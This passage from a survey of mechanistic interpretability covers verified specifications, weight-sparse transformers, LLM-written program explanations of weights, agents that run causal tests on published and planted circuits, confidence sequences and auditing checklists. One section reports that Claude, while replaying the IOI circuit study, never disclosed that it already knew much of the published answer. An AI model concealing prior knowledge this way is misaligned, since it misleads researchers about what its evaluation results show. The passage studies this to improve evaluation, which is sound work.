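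A reader still has to trust the checker and the statement of the theorem. The checker is small, many people use it, and its job doesn't depend on what the proof is about. The statement can contain mistakes that the checker won't catch. "For every sequence whose largest number exceeds 63, the network answers correctly" is true of any network that reads only numbers up to 63, because no such sequence exists, so a checker would accept a proof of it. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so anyone with some mathematics can see that the right thing was proved. The library proofs have more conditions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. If the model differs from the real machine, the guarantee may not hold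 there. Tolmach and Klaus, writing for a company that sells verification, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the difficulty has moved to choosing the specification and the assumptions.

For a network that picks the largest of four numbers, a person can write and check the whole theorem: with these weights and this computer arithmetic, including rounding, the network reaches at least a given accuracy when all input sequences are equally likely. No one knows how to write "this chatbot does not deceive its users" as a theorem. If a language model wrote the definition of deception, any mistake in it would become part of the theorem, and the proof checker could not detect it.

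### Training a network to be readable

The networks that people have read in full were all tiny. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead changed how the network is trained. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Ordinarily, nearly every neuron connects to everything it could, but a neuron with only a few connections has little room to spread one concept across many places.

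They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they trained a mask, much as subnetwork probing does, and replaced each part the mask switched off with that part's average value over ordinary training text. This removes more information than the ablation in the study of how GPT-2 picks a name, which used averages over similar sentences that could still indicate that a name came next. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same overall ability.

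The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In an early layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it selects the matching mark.

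Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were both sufficient and necessary. Keeping only the circuit and averaging out everything else preserved performance on the task, so the circuit is sufficient. Removing the circuit's few nodes from an otherwise intact network severely damaged performance, so it is also necessary. The two directions in Llama that appeared to control carrying in addition passed only the sufficiency test. In GPT-2, backup heads concealed the importance of the name movers, but the sparse circuits seem to have no backups that strong for these tasks.

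A circuit that counts brackets let researchers predict failures nobody had seen. The model must close a nested Python list with two brackets and a simple list with one. The circuit marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Suppose the threshold were 0.15 (all numbers here are invented). Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2 and one in 10 averages 0.1, so the circuit classifies both lists correctly. But two in 40 tokens average 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. It should also mistake a simple list for a nested one if a comment before it contains a stray opening bracket.

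Both predictions came true in the full network, not just in the extracted circuit. The long-list failure also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability. Running the model shows whether such a prediction holds, and a reader with only a plausible story would have had no reason to try those inputs. Successful predictions like these are the best kind of evidence in the study, but they show only that the account is right about those inputs, not what else the neurons do. The researchers found that only some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text.

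Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable. They say such models are unlikely ever to be as capable as frontier models. The team interpreted circuits for three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each task took about a day of a researcher's time. More capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

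To apply the method to ordinary models, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps translating activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" signal from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit worked less well. The researchers call these results preliminary and suggest training sparse models in this way only on narrow topics that matter for safety, such as deception. They also say that full confidence in the circuits would ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing.

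### A program as the explanation

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) uses a language model to speed up the reading without relying on it to judge the explanations. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study one weight at a time, setting it to zero to see at which tokens it affects the model's predictions. Gemini 3 Flash then reads the most affected passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify where the weight matters. For example, a function might return "true" at any word that follows an opening quotation mark.

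The test then switches the weight off everywhere and restores it only where the function returns "true". With $\mathrm{CE}_0$ as the normal loss, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ as the loss without the weight, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ as the loss with the weight restored where the function $f$ says,

$$\text{recovery} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing-\mathrm{CE}_0}$$

If removing the weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010, and restoring it only where the function returns "true" brings the loss back to 2.0002, recovery is 80% (invented numbers). A function that always returned "true" would score 100%, so the researchers also restore the weight only where the function returns "false", which should recover almost nothing. They reject functions that return "true" on more than half of the text. A weight counts as interpretable if its function recovers at least 75% of the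 effect and the opposite function recovers at most 25%.

Huang and colleagues had suggested writing explanations in a programming language when they found GPT-4's labels too vague to check. Gemini's function needs no simulator to decide what "related to" covers, and it scores badly if Gemini misunderstands the weight.

The results depend heavily on testing with new text:

| Model | Interpretable on the text Gemini saw | Interpretable on one new sample | Reliably interpretable over ten new samples |
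|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On text Gemini had seen, the ordinary model's weights looked about a third as interpretable as those of OpenAI's sparse model. Over ten new samples, the proportion fell to about one in forty. With 100 attempts per weight, some function will often fit by chance, and repeating the test on new text removes most of these chance fits. The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31%, which is higher than the strictest figures.

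Sparse training makes individual weights much easier to explain, even by the strictest count. But most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable explanation, and the explanations describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Some are functions that just list particular tokens. Such a function can pass the test, but a person still has to work out why those tokens belong together and what the weight contributes alongside the thousands of others.

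## Agents that design and run their own causal tests

In most of the cases so far, people chose the experiments even when a language model wrote the explanation. Some researchers now give the whole job to agents, which form a hypothesis, write code for an intervention, run it, interpret the result and decide what to try next. Measuring the effect of an intervention still doesn't require a language model's judgment, but a language model makes every decision before and after the measurement.

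### Replaying six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tried this on six circuits that people had already explained, including the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and a set of 64 heads that LLaMA-7B uses to track which object is in which box. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 example prompts and worked on one component at a time. It could patch activations, see which words a head attended to, and use the logit lens, which converts a component's output into next-token probabilities as if it were the network's final vector.

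In each round, the agent read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and requested new experiments. For example, it tried the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to test whether name mover 9.9 responds only to acts of giving. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component. Claude then grouped the components by function without running more experiments.

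GPT-5 scored each explanation by comparing it with the published descriptions of that circuit's groups and picking the description that matched. The agent looked competitive with the experts, though it usually didn't fully agree with them. A simpler system, in which Claude saw one batch of results and could not ask for more, did about as well.

Picking the nearest description is a lenient test. For one of the circuits, the experts had described only two groups, so a random choice would be right half the time. The matching also doesn't test claims that the agent adds. In its final account of head 9.9, the agent claimed that the head works only for human names and that this "makes evolutionary sense". GPT-5 could match that account to the published name movers without checking either claim.

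The published answers were not always right either, so a mismatch with them does not always mean the agent was wrong. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. When Haklay's team ran the head on 150 ordinary texts, it gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases. The box-tracking circuit has 40 heads that its discoverers called value fetchers, because they are supposed to attend to the object in the box in question. On 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 gave that object the most attention more than half the time.

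### Answers the models already knew

When asked what it knew about the IOI circuit, without tools or web access, Claude named all 16 heads in five of the published groups but wrongly added two others to the duplicate token group. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered much of the circuit, though less accurately. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and gave imperfect answers, so nothing in its output would have alerted a reader that it already knew much of the circuit.

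Models can also guess well without remembering the published answer. Claude didn't recognise the box-tracking circuit when asked, but still described a procedure much like the published one. Researchers have explained few circuits in detail, and an attention head has only a few plausible roles, so an informed guess has a good chance of being right.

To see whether the agent used its evidence at all, the researchers scrambled the results before it saw them. They mixed each real result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

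$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

At $\alpha=0$ the agent saw the true results, and at $\alpha=1$ it saw only noise. On the IOI task its score barely changed until $\alpha$ passed 0.7, then fell substantially. If Claude had simply been reciting the published answer, the noise would not have lowered its score.

The stable scores at lower noise are harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary", and shuffling moves that 0.8 to a random word. At $\alpha=0.6$ the agent sees 0.32 on "Mary" and 0.48 on the random word, which is misleading in any one sentence. But the random word changes between sentences while the unrepeated name keeps coming up, so a careful reader could still find the pattern. Claude could also have relied on its memory of the answer. And since strong noise contradicts the remembered answer, the test shows only that Claude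 did not stick to it, not how Claude would do with clear evidence about a circuit it had never read about.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay's team then looked for a score that needs neither published answers nor a judge. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. The procedure, which they call swap-invariance, works as follows:

1. Take two heads and exchange the weights that decide which words each one attends to. Measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move, using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
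2. Restore those weights, exchange the ones that decide what each head writes, and measure again.
3. Average the two results to get a distance between the heads:

$$d(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{\text{attend}}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{\text{write}}}\right)$$

4. Do this for every pair of heads in the circuit, on 40 example prompts.
5. For each head, compare its average distance $a$ from the rest of its group with its average distance $b$ from the nearest other group:

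$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head at distance 0.1 from its own group and 0.2 from the next nearest group scores $s = 0.5$. If the distances were reversed, it would score −0.5. The silhouette score is the average of $s$ over all the heads, and it measures the quality of the whole grouping. Each system produced 15 groupings per circuit.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best of 15 |
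|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were always more coherent than random ones but usually less coherent than the experts'. The comparison with published descriptions had made the gap between the agent and the experts look smaller. The experts' scores were low for a measure that can reach 1, and barely above zero for the colours task. In four of the five circuits, groupings that scored higher also agreed better with the experts' groups.

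No language model affects these numbers once the groups exist. But the score evaluates only how the heads are grouped, so it would be the same if the agent had described every group wrongly. Two heads with very little effect would also look interchangeable, even if their functions differ, because swapping them barely changes the output. The researchers call the method a proof of concept.

### Planted circuits without published explanations

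Planted circuits avoid the memory problem because nobody has published what each part does, so a model can't have learned it. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 networks from InterpBench, leaving out its two IOI networks. They labelled all 163 working components using the program behind each network. Each label has one of five tags, such as "aggregator" for a part that summarises several positions, and a sentence saying what the component does in that task.

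The HyVE agent gets the circuit and five input-output examples, but no description of the task. It observes a component, proposes a role for it, plans an intervention and writes the code to run it. It then decides whether the result supports or refutes the proposal. If it refutes the proposal, it tries again, with up to three hypotheses in all. It sees the list of tags only at the end.

| Measure | Scored by | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
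|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component tag | Exact match | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Component description (0 to 1) | Two LLM judges | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task description | Two LLM judges | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without an error | Count | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores don't rely on a judge, but they need a baseline. In these networks, every attention head is an aggregator or a router, and every MLP layer is a mapper, a combiner or an indicator. Labeling every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper would get 104 of the 163 tags (64%) right without any experiments. Against that baseline, 79% is a modest gain and Qwen's 67% is hardly any.

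GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the descriptions, and the researchers kept the lower of the two scores. Two graduate students then rated a sample covering 17 components and all four models. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}$$

For component descriptions, kappa was 0.83 between the two students and 0.76 between the students and the LLM judges. For task descriptions, it was 0.96 and 0.80. The judges therefore agreed with the students nearly as well as the students agreed with each other, but, as in AuditBench, the judges had a correct answer to compare with.

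The task score is a weaker measure of the agents' causal tests than it seems, because an agent can often guess the task from the five examples. When the researchers removed the testing stage, Gemini still described 69% of the tasks correctly, Claude 65% and GPT-5.4 60%. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with no prescribed procedure. It described as many tasks correctly as HyVE did with the same model, but it ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31, and in four it never loaded the network.

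### Where the agents failed

On the 17 components, the three stronger models nearly always proposed a hypothesis that followed from their own observations. They had more trouble designing a test that could prove the hypothesis wrong and getting the test's code to run.

In the planted network that tracks the fraction of x's, one head averages marks over all earlier positions, attending to each equally. An agent described the head correctly in outline but wrongly added that it attends mainly to the x's. The agent planned to ablate the head and see whether the answer got worse. The answer would get worse whether or not the head favored the x's, so this test could not catch the mistake. Feeding the head a text with more x's and comparing its attention weights would have caught it.

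GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, with an average rating of 1.71 out of 2 against 1.24 for Claude, but nearly half of its code failed, usually because of arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions or miscounted positions at the start of the text. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors. But a program that reads the wrong position may still run and return a number, and the success rate in the table includes such runs.

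Khan's team also tried HyVE on a circuit that developed through ordinary training, which Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They chose ten components, including four that look important but make little causal difference, and worked out reference roles with their own interventions. Three people rated the agents' descriptions:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
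| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini's descriptions had scored highest on the planted circuits, but it often mistook an attention pattern or a logit-lens reading for evidence of a causal role. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but a reversal this large suggests that success on planted circuits does not reliably predict success on natural ones.

Claude's analysis of one head went better. It first proposed that head 16.1 was the main carrier of the third number, but ablating the head did not reduce accuracy. It then proposed that the head was a backup, and ablated it together with two others that carry the same number. Accuracy fell considerably further than it had from ablating only the other two, as the new hypothesis predicted.

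### The judgments around a measurement

The drop in accuracy in that example is a count of wrong sums, so it doesn't depend on who ordered the ablation. But Claude used judgment in deciding to remove three heads together. Without that decision, the only recorded result would have been that ablating head 16.1 alone does nothing, and another agent could have concluded from that correct measurement that the head is irrelevant.

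Choosing the test matters most. An agent that believes a head attends to x's will tend to choose tests that would give the same result whether or not the belief is true, and a second model with the same belief will approve the plan. People also have trouble judging whether a test is sound. Khan's two raters agreed much less about whether a plan soundly tested its hypothesis ($\kappa$ of 0.46 on their larger sample, 0.37 on the smaller) than about whether a finished description was right.

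HyVE also lets the model interpret the result. The agent must write down the result it expects before it runs the code, which is a safeguard, and it is instructed to choose "refute" when the evidence is ambiguous. But the same model decides whether the evidence is ambiguous. A fixed numerical threshold, like the one Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used for their explanations of weights, would remove that judgment.

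HyVE stops testing at the first supported hypothesis, and if all three fail, it keeps the last as a tentative explanation. A reader who sees only the final description can't tell whether the tests supported it.

### Many tries and one score

Suppose a test wrongly supports a false hypothesis 5% of the time. An agent that tries $k$ false hypotheses, each with an independent test, ends up with at least one supported with probability

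$$1-0.95^k$$

If each test has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 14% for HyVE's three tries and 64% for twenty. Stopping early can also make a result look better than it is. If a circuit gives the right answer on 85% of swaps, there is a 20% chance that the first ten all succeed, and an agent that stops there will report a perfect score.

Choosing the best of several runs also raises a score. Haklay's team suggest using the swap score to pick the most coherent of several groupings. On the acronym circuit, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts' grouping. But the agent's 15 groupings averaged −0.02 with a spread of 0.17, and the best of 15 random draws from a distribution with that mean and spread would average about 0.28. Picking the top-scoring grouping may be sensible, but the comparison doesn't show that the agent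 is better than the experts at grouping heads, because the experts had only one grouping.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts statistical methods that allow for such behaviour. The researcher first declares which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and a score between 0 and 1 for each test. The quantity to estimate is the average score over all of them. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at a sample size fixed beforehand. Asiaee replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average, at every sample size at once, with 95% probability. An agent can therefore look after every test and stop whenever it likes. With $\hat\theta_n$ as the average after $n$ tests and $\delta$ as the permitted error rate, the simplest version is

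$$\hat\theta_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}},\qquad \delta_n=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The $\delta_n$ divide the permitted error among all the possible stopping points and add up to exactly $\delta$. After 2,000 tests the interval is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 if the results were checked only once. A more complex version accounts for how much the scores vary. On circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the IOI task, it narrowed the interval to about ±0.005 and needed 102 tests, compared with 1,875 for the simple version, to establish that the largest circuit recovers at least 90% of the behaviour.

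An agent may also concentrate its tests on cases where the explanation seems to fail, which would bias a plain average. Suppose a circuit fails on one kind of swap, which makes up 10% of the declared interventions, and succeeds on all the others. Its true score is 90%, but if the agent runs half its tests on the failing kind, the plain average is 50%. Asiaee's method corrects this by multiplying each score by how common that kind of swap is among the declared interventions, divided by how often the agent chose it. Each success then counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and each failure 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times, so the average returns to 0.5 × 1.8 = 90%.

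These guarantees apply only to a claim fixed in advance. An agent that revises its hypothesis is testing a new claim, and the permitted error has to cover every claim tested. Splitting a total of 5% equally among three hypotheses allows about 1.7% for each. The certified score also applies only to the declared interventions. In one experiment on a network that recognises handwritten digits, a simplified copy agreed with the original 98% of the time when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 56% of the time when the chance was 50%.

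Asiaee is clear that none of this shows the score measures the right thing. The map that made Llama appear to carry the one could pass such a test at any level of confidence, and running more tests would only estimate the same misleading score more precisely.

### Checklists for findings that others can audit

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study found both partly right, but the first two had used methods that made them impossible to compare. To prevent this, Lan's team want the field to develop shared guidelines on a public platform where researchers can also post replications and negative results. Their early examples of guidelines include testing on random models, reporting failures as well as successes, and following up any correlation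 with an intervention.

One example of an audit uses an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from patients' descriptions. The data, code and patching all pass, but the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When the auditors compare "urgent" with "non urgent", several of the supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect.

In an invented example, the logits are 1 for "urgent", 1 for "non urgent" and 2 for an irrelevant word, so the probability of "urgent" is 21%. A patch that only lowers the irrelevant word's logit to 0 raises that probability to 42%, even though the model still doesn't favor "urgent" over "non urgent". Measuring the logit difference between the two answers avoids this problem, but, as in the IOI study, it ignores every other answer. A checklist that always required this measure would impose one group's judgment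 on everyone. Lan and colleagues accept that passing their checks would not prove a finding right.

They have also built a simple auditing tool that prompts a language model to check a circuit's written explanation for clear evidence on each of ten points. A toy account of the IOI circuit passed eight and failed two, because it included no repeat analyses with different random seeds and did not cover what happens when two components tie for removal. The tool could be a useful reminder for authors, but it checks only the write-up, not the experiments, so an invented number would pass as easily as a real one. Language models can also recall the IOI circuit from training, so this example is a poor test of whether the tool can assess an unfamiliar claim.

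A stronger audit reruns the code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) used agents to check whether a study's code runs, whether its results replicate and whether they generalise. On 30 pieces of interpretability research by people and by AI agents, the auditing agents' verdicts agreed with those of human experts, and they found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. Rerunning the code settles whether it gives the same number, but the agents also judge whether that number supports the conclusion, which is still a matter of opinion.

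Asiaee's own checklist is narrower and easier to apply without a judge. Asiaee asks authors to state the inputs, interventions and score, report a confidence sequence, disclose how any adaptive sampling worked, and either correct for the number of candidates tried or admit that the result is optimistic. A reader can verify these points only if the record includes failed attempts. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), Arnau Marin-Llobet and Javier Ferrando describe InterpAgent, which keeps such a record, linking each hypothesis about a feature to its tests and their numerical results. Khan and colleagues likewise recommend that failed and incomplete experiments stay visible to human reviewers. For head 16.1, a complete log would include the first hypothesis and the ablation that refuted it, so a reader would know to hold the second hypothesis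 to the stricter 1.7% threshold.
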